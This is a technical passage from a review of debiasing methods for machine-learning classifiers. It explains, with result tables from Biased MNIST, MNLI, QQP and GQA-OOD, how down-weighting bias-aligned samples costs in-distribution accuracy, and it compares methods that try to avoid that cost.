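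To determine how much of a particular loss is avoidable, researchers need a reference model trained without the cue. Such a model is easy to build when the cue is a synthetic token, because they can randomise the token without changing the task. It is much harder to build when the cue is negation or word overlap in MNLI, because changing these words usually changes the meaning and often the correct label.

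## How the loss varies with the strength of the bias

Researchers can choose how reliable a synthetic cue is, and so measure how the loss of in-distribution (ID) accuracy depends on the bias strength ρ. Han and colleagues trained on Biased MNIST at three values of ρ and on the original MNIST digits, which have no coloured backgrounds.

### Strong bias on Biased MNIST

They tried each method with three biased models: the single-pixel network, the background-only network and a copy of the main model. GGE is GGD with λ = 1, and annealed GGD raises λ from 0 to 1. The test data always have the same ρ as the training data, so every figure is an ID accuracy, given as a percentage with the spread over four runs.

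| Training | Biased model | No colours | ρ = 0.990 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 98.78 ± 0.15 | 99.76 ± 0.06 | 99.82 ± 0.08 | 99.80 ± 0.09 |
| GGE | Single-pixel | 98.64 ± 0.04 | 98.69 ± 0.56 | 98.16 ± 1.00 | 86.84 ± 6.35 |
| GGE | Background only | 98.77 ± 0.07 | 99.01 ± 0.42 | 99.38 ± 0.39 | 91.25 ± 1.98 |
| GGE | Copy | 93.88 ± 8.87 | 94.65 ± 5.41 | 90.61 ± 1.48 | 76.24 ± 3.74 |
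| GGD, annealed | Single-pixel | 99.14 ± 0.05 | 99.64 ± 0.30 | 99.28 ± 0.15 | 99.25 ± 0.35 |
| GGD, annealed | Background only | 99.07 ± 0.13 | 99.82 ± 0.05 | 99.68 ± 0.10 | 99.41 ± 0.41 |
| GGD, annealed | Copy | 98.94 ± 0.05 | 99.27 ± 0.27 | 99.34 ± 0.27 | 99.46 ± 0.21 |
| RUBi | Single-pixel | 98.90 ± 0.04 | 99.15 ± 0.29 | 99.21 ± 0.67 | 92.15 ± 7.71 |
| RUBi | Background only | 98.70 ± 0.06 | 99.59 ± 0.33 | 98.79 ± 1.07 | 90.16 ± 4.35 |
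| RUBi | Copy | Failed | 89.14 ± 8.02 | 95.77 ± 5.18 | 83.67 ± 11.51 |

With the single-pixel network, GGE loses 1.1 points at ρ = 0.990 and 1.7 at 0.995, but 13.0 at 0.999. RUBi follows the same pattern with both explicit biased models, although its runs at ρ = 0.999 vary so much that the size of its loss there is uncertain. Annealed GGD stays within 0.6 points of ordinary training throughout.

To show what the methods gained in exchange, the next table gives their accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test at ρ = 0, where every image is bias-conflicting.

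| Training | Biased model | ρ = 0.990 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 77.8% | 53.8% | 10.4% |
| GGE | Single-pixel | 92.8% | 91.3% | 67.6% |
| GGE | Copy | 79.4% | 69.7% | 38.7% |
| GGD, annealed | Single-pixel | 91.8% | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| GGD, annealed | Copy | 83.3% | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| RUBi | Single-pixel | 87.4% | 77.8% | 30.3% |
| RUBi | Copy | 27.4% | 16.2% | 10.2% |

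Not every debiasing method loses more ID accuracy as ρ grows. Han and colleagues also tested ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues introduced with this dataset. ReBias trains the main model's features to be statistically independent of the biased model's, and does not reweight the training samples. With the single-pixel network, its ID accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of ordinary training at all three bias strengths. But it gained much less robustness, reaching 32.8% on the ρ = 0 test after training at ρ = 0.999.

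### Why the loss jumps near ρ = 1

Effective sample size offers an explanation for the jump. A colour model that has learned the correlation exactly gives the digit paired with a colour a probability of ρ. Under 1 − b weighting, each aligned image then has a weight of 1 − ρ, and each conflicting image has a weight close to 1. With N training images, both groups have a total weight of about (1 − ρ)N, and the effective sample size is

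n_eff ≈ (2(1 − ρ)N)² / ((1 − ρ)N) = 4(1 − ρ)N

This is four times the number of conflicting images.

| ρ | Conflicting images | Effective sample size | ID loss of GGE, single-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 600 | about 2,400 | 1.1 points |
| 0.995 | 300 | about 1,200 | 1.7 points |
| 0.999 | 60 | about 240 | 13.0 points |

The balance between aligned and conflicting images is the same in all three rows, so it can't explain the jump. Under-fitted labels can't explain it either, because all ten digits lose about the same amount of weight.

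Lost information accounts for only about one point of the ID loss. GGE's whole loss at ρ = 0.990 is also about one point, but that small loss hides two problems. GGE's network was only 92.8% accurate on conflicting images, so it had learned the shapes less well than a network trained on plain digits, and it still used colour to some extent.

At ρ = 0.999, GGE's network correctly classified about 87% of aligned images and 68% of conflicting ones, so on average it still followed the colour. If the bias had been reversed, accuracy would have been lower on aligned images than on conflicting ones. The explanation that best fits this end of the sweep is that the network learned less well because it had too few useful images.

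### A biased model that can see the digit

With a copy of the main model as the biased model, GGE lost more ID accuracy at every bias strength, though its four runs at ρ = 0.990 vary too much for a firm conclusion there. The copy can learn the digits' shape as well as their colour. At ρ = 0.990, an ordinary network classifies 78% of unseen conflicting images correctly, so the copy probably down-weights many of the images that the main model most needs.

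This cannot be the reason for the 23.6-point loss at ρ = 0.999, where an ordinary network gets only 10% of unseen conflicting images right. A possible cause is that the copy memorised the 60 conflicting training images, so that they lost their weight too. The single-pixel network can't do this because its input doesn't show the strokes. Han and colleagues report that GGE with the copy became very unstable late in training, when memorisation would have the most effect.

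At all three strengths, annealing raised this version's ID accuracy and its accuracy at ρ = 0. The ID loss with λ = 1 was therefore not needed for robustness. RUBi with a copy did even worse, scoring below ordinary training on both tests at every strength.

The two biased models differ in the same way when the images have no colours. The single-pixel network's probabilities stay nearly even, so all images keep similar weights and GGE loses only 0.1 points. With the copy, GGE averaged 93.9% with a spread of 8.9, which is roughly what three normal runs and one run near 80% would produce. A biased model that can learn the task can therefore lower accuracy even when the data contain no bias.

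### Magnitude and prevalence

A single ρ describes the bias in Biased MNIST because every colour predicts its digit equally reliably. In most real data, some values of a feature predict the label and others do not. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits bias strength into two quantities.

The magnitude of a feature value a, such as a red background, measures how far this value shifts the distribution of labels y:

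M(a) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels' overall distribution and their distribution among samples with attribute a. On Biased MNIST, using natural logarithms, it is 0 at ρ = 0.1, 0.37 at ρ = 0.5 and 3.8 at ρ = 0.99. It is infinite at ρ = 1 because some labels never occur with a given colour.

The prevalence is the share of samples that contain any value with a magnitude above a threshold θ:

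prevalence = Σ P(a), over all values a with M(a) > θ

Samples without such a value are bias-neutral. They are neither aligned nor conflicting, because their bias feature points to no label in particular.

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 for the usual benchmarks, 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS. COCO is a large collection of everyday photos in which skateboards appear mostly with men, and COMPAS is a dataset of criminal risk scores whose bias feature is race.

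Prevalence tends to be low when a cue is rare, because the absence of a rare cue is weak evidence about the label. Suppose half of all photos have label A and half have label B, and a cue appears in 8% of photos, always with A. The photos without the cue are then 42% of all photos with label A and 50% with label B, so the absence of the cue favours B by only 54% to 46%. Those photos are bias-neutral. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that, with two labels, both values of a two-valued cue can be strong predictors only if the cue is about as common as its label. Even then, if both the cue and the label are rare, the common value of the cue predicts almost nothing.

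Not all real data has low prevalence, however. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that heavy makeup and gender in CelebA are related in much the same way as the label and bias feature in the synthetic benchmarks.

### Weak or absent bias

To test weaker bias, Kuang and colleagues built several versions of Colored MNIST and of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photos whose bias feature is a type of image corruption such as fog. They scored models on a balanced test set in which nine tenths of the samples have a colour or corruption that does not match their label. This test set is in-distribution only for models trained on unbiased data.

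For the other versions, the table shows the ID accuracy of ordinary training and Learning from Failure (LfF), calculated by weighting the reported accuracy on each kind of sample by that kind's share of the training data. The calculation assumes that all colours and corruptions are equally common. The last column is the change in accuracy on conflicting samples.

| Training data | ID, ordinary | ID, LfF | Change in ID accuracy | Change on conflicting samples |
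|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, no bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | −24.0 | – |
| Colored MNIST, all colours at ρ = 0.5 | 94.4% | 74.3% | −20.1 | −22.7 |
| Colored MNIST, one colour at 98% | 91.2% | 66.1% | −25.1 | −27.3 |
| Colored MNIST, all colours at ρ = 0.98 | 98.5% | 57.3% | −41.2 | +17.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, no bias | 67.9% | 52.0% | −15.9 | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, all at ρ = 0.5 | 71.5% | 57.1% | −14.4 | −7.5 |
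| Corrupted CIFAR-10, one corruption at 98% | 67.6% | 56.4% | −11.2 | −8.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, all at ρ = 0.98 | 88.8% | 72.0% | −16.8 | +5.9 |

LfF lowers in-distribution accuracy whether the bias is strong or weak, but it improves accuracy on conflicting samples only when the bias is both strong and widespread. When the bias is weak or confined to one colour, accuracy on conflicting samples falls too.

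Kuang and colleagues also varied magnitude and prevalence separately on Colored MNIST. LfF's accuracy rose as the colours became more reliable, then fell once the correlation was very strong. It generally kept rising as more colours became biased. These results measure how well LfF debiases, but not how much ID accuracy it loses.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure on weakly biased data to the bias-neutral samples. LfF relies on the aligned samples being easy for its biased model and the others being hard. If most samples are neutral, the biased model can lower its loss on them only by learning the digits. LfF then gives these samples little weight because their loss is low, even though they are the best source of information about the core feature. Kuang and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked the weights during training with one biased colour.

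A further check supports the explanation. Scrambling the images shown to the biased model, so that it could hardly learn the digits, raised LfF's accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST from 70.2% to 93.2%. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered only to 57.3%, perhaps because scrambling preserves texture and colour, which also help identify the objects.

When the training data are unbiased, the loss therefore occurs because the biased model mistakenly learns the task instead of a cue. It can't come from a shortage of conflicting samples, since the data contain plenty of images whose colour doesn't predict the digit, or from lost colour information, since the colour carries no information about the digit.

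### How large is the loss near balance?

The loss was much smaller in other experiments on nearly balanced data. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (Arora and Mazumder, 2023) tested LfF on another version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, whose corruptions are mostly noise and blur.

| Training data | Ordinary | LfF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.95 | 41.3% | 58.8% | +17.5 |
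| ρ = 0.6 | 73.0% | 71.3% | −1.7 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 74.6% | 71.8% | −2.9 |

In this test set, 9,000 of the 10,000 images are bias-conflicting, so it does not measure in-distribution accuracy. Arora and Mazumder report no spread for these runs, so the 1.7-point loss may be noise. On a test set with the same proportions, Kuang and colleagues measured an 8.9-point loss at ρ = 0.5, from 64.3% to 55.4%. Both studies found that LfF lowers accuracy when the bias is weak, but the size of the loss evidently depends on the corruptions and training details.

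Arora and Mazumder also tested the effect of having fewer conflicting samples while keeping their share of the data fixed. At ρ = 0.95, they trained on a random tenth of the data, which reduced the conflicting images from about 2,500 to 250. LfF's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 17.5 points to 1.3. They attribute this to overfitting, because LfF concentrates training on very few images. On a tenth of BFFHQ, the face dataset, LfF was no better than ordinary training.

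Bias strength alone therefore doesn't determine how well down-weighting works. A dataset with ρ = 0.999 and tens of millions of images would contain many thousands of conflicting samples, so it might not show the jump in loss seen on Biased MNIST.

### Natural language data

Researchers can't set ρ in a natural dataset, but they can compare datasets by the share of examples a biased model classifies correctly. Utama and colleagues' word-overlap model classified almost 80% of QQP correctly, and it was confident and correct on a much larger share of QQP than of MNLI. Down-weighting based on this model therefore affects a larger share of QQP.

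The in-distribution losses are consistent with this difference, since product of experts lost far more accuracy on QQP's duplicates than on MNLI. But two datasets are too few to establish a trend, and QQP has only two labels, which makes under-fitting one of them more damaging.

Adding counterexamples can change the outcome while hardly changing the overall strength of the bias. The 2,500 PAWS pairs that Utama and colleagues added to QQP made up less than 1% of the training data, yet they pushed the product-of-experts model strongly towards answering "not a duplicate" on PAWS. A small group of conflicting samples can dominate training when the loss removes most of the weight from the other samples.

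Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment on question answering, using a copy of the main model as the biased model. They used SQuAD's development set as the ID test and a version with misleading sentences added to the passages as the OOD test. The scores are F1, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Training | SQuAD (ID) | Misleading sentences (OOD) | With extra examples, ID | With extra examples, OOD |
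|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 ± 0.2 | 46.6 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 0.2 | 50.1 ± 0.4 |
| GGE | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 48.1 ± 0.1 | 87.0 ± 0.6 | 52.4 ± 0.5 |
| GGD, annealed | 87.9 ± 0.2 | 48.4 ± 0.2 | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 53.9 ± 0.1 |

The last two columns show results for models that also trained on some passages with misleading sentences. These passages came from the same adversarial dataset as the OOD test, which may explain part of the higher OOD scores. GGE's advantage over ordinary training still grew from 1.4 points to 2.3, and annealed GGD's grew from 1.8 to 3.8.

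Neither method clearly lost ID accuracy on SQuAD, whereas GGE with a copy of the main model did on Biased MNIST. Han and colleagues suspect that the copy captured little useful bias on SQuAD, which would also explain the small gains. Using a copy is therefore not harmful on every dataset. The harm depends on which training samples the copy solves and how confidently it solves them.

### Balanced training data in GQA-OOD

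GQA-OOD, the benchmark with balanced training answers, groups its test questions by topic and type of answer, such as the colour of a bag, then splits each group into questions with common answers (the head) and questions with rare ones (the tail). The questions come from GQA's test set, so overall accuracy is at least close to in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy on the tail is the harder test of robustness.

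Han and colleagues based the biased model on either the question alone or the answer frequencies within groups of questions. They tried dividing the questions into 115 broad groups and into 133,328 narrow ones. They took the figures for group up-weighting and LNL from Shrestha and colleagues. LNL is an explicit method that trains features to contain as little information about the groups as possible. All figures are percentages.

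| Method | Bias feature | All | Head | Tail | Mean of head and tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 46.9 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| LfF | Inferred | 47.1 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| RUBi | Question | 45.5 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| RUBi | Broad groups | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| RUBi | Narrow groups | 20.5 | 22.3 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Group up-weighting | Broad groups | – | – | – | 26.4 |
| Group up-weighting | Narrow groups | – | – | – | 26.2 |
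| LNL | Broad groups | – | – | – | 32.4 |
| LNL | Narrow groups | – | – | – | 10.7 |
| GGE | Broad groups | 49.0 | 52.1 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| GGE | Narrow groups | 47.8 | 50.4 | 43.7 | 47.1 |

RUBi, group up-weighting and LNL all score below ordinary training, most of them by a wide margin. When RUBi uses groups as its bias feature, its accuracy collapses on both common (head) and rare (tail) answers, so it did not simply trade accuracy on common answers for accuracy on rare ones.

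These failures show that explicit methods are not always safe when there is little bias. The biased models' low confidence protected GGE, but group up-weighting has no such protection because its weights depend only on group size, not on whether the group predicts the answer. When there are many small groups, a few questions can receive very large weights.

LfF lost no accuracy on GQA-OOD, although it lost a lot on unbiased Colored MNIST. The GQA-OOD questions are hard, with ordinary accuracy below 50%, so the biased model probably solved too few of them confidently to distort the weights. An implicit method seems most likely to do harm on unbiased data when the task is easy enough for its biased model to learn.

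### When every sample is aligned

At ρ = 0.998, conflicting images still produced over 60% of an ordinary network's total loss, but at ρ = 1 there are none, so reweighting has no samples to emphasise. An accurate colour model gives the correct label of every training image a probability near 1, and all the weights shrink towards zero. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation of GGD, since the main model cannot learn to do without the cue even if the biased model has found it.

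If the weights were exactly equal, down-weighting would only act like a lower learning rate, so the main model would learn the colour rule more slowly but keep its ID accuracy. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this case on four image datasets in *BiasEdit*. Every training sample is aligned, so accuracy on aligned test samples is ID accuracy. The table gives aligned accuracy first and conflicting accuracy second, averaged over three runs.

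| Dataset | Ordinary | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 100.0% / 0.6% | 100.0% / 1.1% | 100.0% / 0.7% |
| BFFHQ | 99.3% / 38.0% | 97.9% / 39.5% | 90.5% / 34.2% |
| Dogs & Cats | 97.3% / 20.0% | 83.5% / 30.4% | 71.6% / 40.1% |
| Waterbirds | 95.1% / 21.7% | 83.5% / 39.9% | 48.4% / 63.1% |

On Colored MNIST, as expected, LfF neither loses ID accuracy nor gains accuracy on conflicting images. But on Dogs & Cats and Waterbirds, it loses 12 to 14 points of ID accuracy and becomes more accurate on conflicting images, even though it was trained on none. LfF can still weight aligned photos differently because some show the cue more clearly than others. For example, a waterbird in front of a narrow strip of water may be harder for the biased model to classify than one on an open lake, so LfF would give that photo more weight.

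A model can become more accurate on conflicting images without recognising the animals better. The last three datasets have only two labels, so if a model uses only the cue, its accuracies on aligned and conflicting images average 50%, whether it follows the cue or does the opposite. Better recognition should therefore raise that average. LfF raised it from 58.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 58.7% to 56.9% on Dogs & Cats. LfF with BiasEnsemble had a lower average than ordinary training on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it was also more accurate on conflicting images than on aligned ones, which is a case of bias over-estimation.

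Seo and colleagues selected these models by their accuracy on ID validation data. When they instead used conflicting accuracy on the test set, LfF's aligned accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 83.5% to 63.6%, and its conflicting accuracy rose from 39.9% to 71.6%. Much of the apparent ID loss at ρ = 1 can thus come from the choice of when to stop training.

To make up for the missing samples, Seo and colleagues used an image-editing model to create new ones, for example by turning a photo of a young woman into one of a young man. A model trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged dataset scored 96.9% on aligned and 59.0% on conflicting images of Dogs & Cats, well above LfF on both. The edited images add information that the editing model learned from other data, which reweighting the original photos could not supply.

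## Methods that keep the down-weighted samples

Several methods try to debias a model while still training on the samples that the biased model solves. Each one changes a different part of down-weighting, so its results are also evidence about why in-distribution (ID) accuracy drops. If ID accuracy recovers and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy holds, the part that changed probably caused some of the loss. If ID accuracy recovers but OOD accuracy falls, the main model may simply be using the bias feature again. Annealed GGD, which keeps the solved samples in training early on, recovered ID accuracy and held OOD accuracy on VQA, and mostly did so on Biased MNIST.

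### Softer targets in place of smaller weights

Confidence regularization, the method that Utama and colleagues proposed in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every sample but asks the main model to be less certain about the biased ones. An ordinary BERT, the teacher, first trains on the same data and gives each label j a probability tⱼ. The method then flattens these probabilities according to b, the biased model's probability for the true label:

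qⱼ = tⱼ^(1 − b) / Σₖ tₖ^(1 − b)

A new BERT trains on the flattened probabilities q with cross-entropy, L = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability it predicts for label j. The gradient on the true label's logit is p − q for that label.

Suppose the teacher gives an MNLI pair probabilities of 0.95 for entailment (the true label), 0.04 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. The table shows the resulting targets, and the gradient when the main model still gives each label a probability of 1/3.

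| b | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Gradient on entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

At b = 0.9, the gradient is about as small as the −0.10 of product of experts, so the method does not restore much of the early training signal. The two methods differ later in training, because the loss on this sample is lowest at an entailment probability of 0.42 rather than at certainty, as it is under product of experts. If the main model uses word overlap to raise entailment to 0.9, the gradient becomes +0.48 and training lowers the model's confidence again. Entailment still has the highest target, so a model that fitted the targets exactly would predict the same labels as the teacher.

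The results below are percent accuracy, averaged over five runs except on MNLI-hard.

| ID test → OOD test | ID, ordinary | ID, confidence regularization | OOD, ordinary | OOD, confidence regularization | OOD, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| MNLI → MNLI-hard | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 0.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
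| FEVER → Symmetric v1 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 1.5 |
| FEVER → Symmetric v2 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |

Confidence regularization did not reduce in-distribution accuracy on either dataset. It matched product of experts on HANS but gained only half as much on MNLI-hard.

Utama and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately. In one version, they trained on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, which is called self-distillation, and got 84.6% on MNLI and 64.4% on HANS. This version uses no information about the bias, so over three points of the HANS gain seem to come from the general regularising effect of soft targets. In the other version, they used ordinary labels, multiplied each sample's loss by the flattened probability of its true label, and got 84.7% on MNLI and 65.3% on HANS.

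The second version down-weights samples without reducing ID accuracy. In the example, its weight falls from 0.94 to 0.42 as b rises from 0.05 to 0.9, whereas a weight of 1 − b would fall from 0.95 to 0.1. With three labels, the weight cannot drop below a third if the teacher ranks the true label first. The loss of ID accuracy therefore seems to come from weights close to zero, which nearly discard samples. However, the milder weights gained only about half as much on HANS as the full method.

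The full method may keep its ID accuracy partly because it still uses word overlap as weak evidence. A less confident preference for entailment still gives the right answer on most of MNLI, and the rest of the sentence can override it more easily on HANS. The method's calibration error on MNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 9.0 for ordinary training and 7.7 for product of experts.

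### Where soft targets run out of signal

On QQP, confidence regularization both lost ID accuracy and gained little robustness. The figures are percentages over five runs.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 |
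| Confidence regularization | 85.0 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 91.0 ± 1.8 | 19.8 ± 1.3 |

Utama and colleagues attribute the loss of in-distribution accuracy to the large number of QQP pairs that the word-overlap model solves with high confidence. Most targets are then nearly uniform and give little information about the right answer. With two labels and a teacher that assigns the correct one a probability of 0.95, the target for that label is only 0.57 at b = 0.9, so a small error can flip the main model's answer.

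Adding unbiased data to the training set helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on other PAWS pairs, and ordinary BERT reached 71.6%. Soft targets, like down-weighting, thus depend on having enough samples that the biased model cannot solve.

### Relaxing the correction during training

The annealing method for unknown biases, described earlier, gradually makes the biased model less confident. At step t of T, it replaces the biased model's probability bⱼ for label j with

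bⱼ^α / Σₖ bₖ^α, where α = 1 − t(1 − a)/T

Utama and colleagues used a final value a of 0.8, which is a small change. A probability of 0.9 for the true label, with 0.05 for each of the others, becomes 0.83. Under 1 − b weighting, this raises the sample's weight from 0.10 to 0.17. The relative increase is larger for very confident predictions. At 0.99, the weight nearly triples, from 0.010 to 0.028.

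The table gives their results for product of experts with the shallow BERT as the biased model. The QQP and PAWS columns are F1 scores for the label shown, and the others are accuracies.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
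| Product of experts, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 80.7 | 59.8 |

Annealing recovered about a third of the in-distribution loss on MNLI and QQP, but it lowered scores by 1.7 points on HANS and 9.6 on PAWS. In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores both rose only on FEVER, where there was hardly any loss to recover.

The restored training data may not be the only cause of the recovery. Raising probabilities to the power 0.8 is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1.25, so it also corrects some of the shallow model's deliberate overconfidence. Xiong and colleagues found that calibrating a shallow BERT from the start recovered a similar amount of MNLI accuracy, with no loss on HANS.

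The choice of loss made more difference than annealing. With the same shallow model, confidence regularization scored 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS. It lost 0.6 points of ID accuracy, compared with 3.8 for product of experts, and its OOD accuracy was less than a point lower than that of product of experts. A biased model that flags too many samples does less harm if the main model still trains on a correct, if uncertain, target for each one.

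### Returning gradient to selected samples

Attribution-guided product of experts restores the gradient only on samples where the main and biased models seem to rely on different words. Modarressi and colleagues estimate each token's influence by multiplying its embedding by the gradient of the predicted label's logit. The cosine similarity s between the two models' lists of influences then sets the mix of losses:

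L = s\* × (product-of-experts loss) + α(1 − s\*) × (cross-entropy)

s\* = s^(c^β)

Here c is the combined probability of the true label under product of experts, and α and β are constants, both set to 1 for MNLI. The exponent limits the effect to samples that the combined models get right. For the earlier aligned pair with b = 0.9, the gradient at the start of training is −0.15 if s = 0.9 and −0.48 if s = 0.3, with s\* held fixed. Product of experts alone would give −0.10, and ordinary training would give −0.67. For a conflicting sample with b = 0.05, the exponent is close to zero and s\* is close to 1, so the gradient stays near −0.95 whether the similarity s is 0.9 or 0.3.

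As reported in the section on discarded samples, this recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost on MNLI without reducing accuracy on HANS. The remaining loss is consistent with lost information, but it could also arise because similarity between word lists is only a rough guide to which samples are useful. For example, two models can both attend to "not" while only one identifies what it negates.

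In the same set of replications, debiased focal loss, which does not use attributions, scored 83.9% on MNLI and 66.1% on HANS. That is one point higher on MNLI than attribution-guided training and two points lower on HANS, where its runs had a standard deviation of 2.8. The biased models for the two methods were also trained differently, so the comparison does not show how much the attributions contribute.

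### Hiding the core feature from the biased model

Debias in Destruction (DiD) is the scrambling method that Kuang and colleagues tested on unbiased data. They cut each image into patches and shuffle the patches before giving the image to the biased model. Shuffling destroys the shape of a digit but keeps its colour. In text, they shuffle the words. The main model still trains on intact inputs.

The next table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting samples when the training data were biased.

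| Training data | Ordinary | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, all colours at ρ = 0.5 | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| Colored MNIST, one colour at 98% | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
| Colored MNIST, all colours at ρ = 0.98 | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, all at ρ = 0.5 | 62.5% | 55.0% | 62.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, one corruption at 98% | 55.9% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, all at ρ = 0.98 | 29.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |

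Under weak or rare bias, DiD removed most of the damage done by Learning from Failure (LfF). Under strong and widespread bias, it barely changed accuracy on conflicting samples but raised it on aligned ones. The reported averages imply that in-distribution accuracy at ρ = 0.98 rose by roughly 20 points on Colored MNIST and 8 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, about half of what LfF had lost on each. These estimates use rounded figures and could be off by a point or two. They suggest that even with strong bias, a biased model that learns the task can cause much of the in-distribution loss.

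DiD also improved Just Train Twice on data whose bias nobody had inserted.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Just Train Twice with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, average | 95.8% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| CivilComments, average | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| MNLI, average | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
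| MNLI, worst group | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% |

Average and worst-group accuracy rose together in all three cases, so the improvement did not come from relying on the shortcut again. On CelebA, though, average accuracy was nine points lower than with ordinary training. DiD also requires a transformation that destroys the core feature but preserves the bias. Shuffling preserves colour and word overlap, but not a cue such as the position of a digit in an image.

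### Choosing between the label and a debiased teacher

Introspective Distillation (IntroD) tries to avoid reversed answer distributions by restoring the original label wherever debiasing has gone too far. In *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, Niu and Zhang (2021) start from a single model with a separate branch for the shortcut, such as guessing the answer from the question alone. With the branch included, the model acts as an "ID-teacher". Subtracting the branch's direct effect gives the predictions of an "OOD-teacher", which is only an approximation because no OOD data are used.

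For each training sample, the method compares the cross-entropy of the two teachers on the correct answer:

w = (loss of ID-teacher) / (loss of ID-teacher + loss of OOD-teacher)

target = w × (true label) + (1 − w) × (OOD-teacher's prediction)

A student with an ordinary architecture learns from these targets. The ratio w is LfF's sample weight with the two teachers in place of the biased and main models. But IntroD uses w to choose a target whose probabilities always add up to 1.

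If the ID-teacher gives the correct answer a score of 0.9 and the OOD-teacher gives it 0.6, w is 0.17 and the student's target for that answer is 0.67. The method gives more weight to the debiased teacher when the answer is easy. If the ID-teacher gives 0.3 and the OOD-teacher gives 0.8, w is 0.84 and the target is 0.97, close to the original label.

To illustrate over-correction, Niu and Zhang use a question about the colour of a man's shirt, in a photo with one man in blue and another in white. "Blue" and "white" should both count as correct. But "white" is the usual answer to such questions in training, so the OOD-teacher unfairly penalizes it, while the ID-teacher does not.

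A hard version uses only the label if the ID-teacher's loss is at least as high as the OOD-teacher's, and only the OOD-teacher's prediction otherwise. Because the ID-teacher usually fits the training data better, most samples use the OOD-teacher's prediction. Niu and Zhang use this version when the OOD-teacher is relatively weak.

IntroD reportedly keeps competitive OOD accuracy on VQA-CP and loses little ID accuracy on VQA v2, or even gains some over ordinary training. This would fit the explanation based on under-fitted labels. However, the ratio w was below 0.05 for 9.6% of training samples in VQA-CP v2 but only 0.4% in VQA v2, so the separate student trained for the ID test rarely had a strong bias to unlearn.

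### Averaging an ordinary and a robust model

The methods so far all train a single model to do well on both tests. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, keep two models at test time, an ordinary one and a robust one. They divide each model's logits by a temperature, chosen so that the model's average confidence on ID validation data equals its accuracy there. Then they average the two models' probabilities.

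When the models disagree on a two-label task, averaging their probabilities selects the more confident model's label. Without calibration, one model's overconfidence can therefore change the prediction. Suppose the ordinary model gives label A 0.7 and the robust model gives label B 0.8. The average is 0.55 for B, so the ensemble chooses B. If the ordinary model were overconfident and gave A 0.99, the ensemble would choose A with 0.595.

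Averaged over 11 datasets with natural shifts, such as satellite images from new countries, the ensemble did better than either model on both tests.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
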